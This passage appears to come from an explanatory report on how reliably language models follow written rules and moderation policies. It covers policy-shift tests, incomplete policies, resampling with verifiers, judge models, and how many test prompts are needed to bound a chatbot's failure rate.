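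Accuracy was a poor guide to compliance. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered 87% and 86% of queries correctly, but GPT-4.1 committed 782 violations and GPT-4.1 mini committed 1,077. A company that checks only whether its chatbot's answers are correct would miss this difference.

Content policies, which tell a moderation model which posts or images to flag, offer a sharper test of whether models follow new rules as well as familiar ones. A model may learn in training what is usually harmful, then flag that content whatever policy it receives. It would still do well as long as the new policy resembled the usual one. Researchers can detect this by changing the policy and keeping the content the same, so that the right decision changes.

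*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested whether models follow a changed policy on risky images. Existing models often recognized the risky content but did not reliably follow the changed policy. A model trained for changing policies did better. This suggests that models follow familiar policies more reliably than new ones, at least for images.

Many earlier moderation models could hardly accept a new policy. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard has 14 fixed categories. Developers can exempt a category, but structural changes require retraining. Developers can still put other definitions in the prompt. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did this to replace the categories of Llama Guard 4 with the policy of the social network Bluesky. But a model that accepts new definitions may not apply them well.

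Newer moderation models read the policy each time they run. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* recommends using the gpt-oss-safeguard models to classify content against a policy the developer provides. TechInformed reports that these models beat OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking on the company's internal test with several policies, but that classifiers trained on many labeled examples can still outperform them on some complex risks.

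Sometimes the rules themselves are incomplete. The company's ban on quoting prices, for example, doesn't say whether the chatbot may confirm a price the customer mentions. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) built a test in which an organization's written policy has gaps like this, so an agent can comply with the text and still do the wrong thing. Existing memory methods, which treat the written policy as correct, almost never succeeded. A method that revised the agent's understanding of the policy after feedback from tests closed up to 82% of the gap to a human expert. Following the written policy more closely would not have solved this problem, because the policy left out information the agent needed.

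### Checking responses and trying again

Developers can check each response before using it and generate another if it fails. If a model succeeds 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 94%.

Of the remedies that Dong and colleagues tried, the most effective was to draw several responses to each prompt and count the prompt as passed if any response passed the verifier. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B did better on reliable@10 than Llama 3.3 70B did with one. The benefit leveled off at around 12 samples. The method used the test's own verifier to choose among responses, so the results show what is possible with a perfect check, which a developer can easily write for a constraint such as a word limit.

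More attempts help less when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, three models got five attempts at each prompt. The share of prompts with at least one success rose by at most 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected if the attempts had been independent. The models could handle only one or two more constraints. After several similar failures, a developer will probably gain more by changing the task, such as by splitting it into two prompts, than by trying again. *AGENTIF* (2025), which tests models on agent instructions averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, also recommends splitting long instructions.

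The same study tested two other remedies. Asking a model to check and revise its own response raised complete success by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7. Asking for a plan first did not consistently help. Revision doesn't require a verifier, but the model may overlook the same mistake twice.

A judge model can replace the verifier for constraints such as politeness. How well this works depends on the judge's errors and on how often the chatbot complies. In SEQUOR's validation, the judge accepted 88.3% of responses that met a constraint and 0.7% of those that broke it. At these rates, if half of the chatbot's responses comply, about 99% of the accepted ones do too. If only 5% comply, the figure falls to 87%, because there are many more bad responses for the judge to accept by mistake. Real results would probably be worse.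 The bad responses in the validation were written to break the constraint, which makes them easier to spot than accidental failures, and the researchers had removed the most subjective constraints.

Such a check tests only some properties of a response, so a response can pass and still answer the customer badly. If a format has a known grammar, constrained decoding guarantees valid syntax without repeated attempts.

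Knowing in advance which prompts will fail would save work, but asking the model barely helps. Dong and colleagues had two Qwen models rate their confidence before answering, and the ratings predicted success hardly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.52. A probe on the models' internal states reached 0.76, still too unreliable to replace checking the finished response.

Before choosing a model, the company can test candidates on its own rules, using prompts drawn at random from the kinds its customers send. If a model follows the rules on all 59 prompts in a test, the company can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below 5%, because a model that failed 5% of the time would pass all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 prompts without a failure.

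Because failures cluster on particular prompts, the company should test many different prompts rather than rerun a few. The prompts should include the full list of rules, as well as rude customers and long conversations if the chatbot will face them. The company also has to repeat the test when it changes the model or the rules, since a new rule can affect how well the model follows the old ones.
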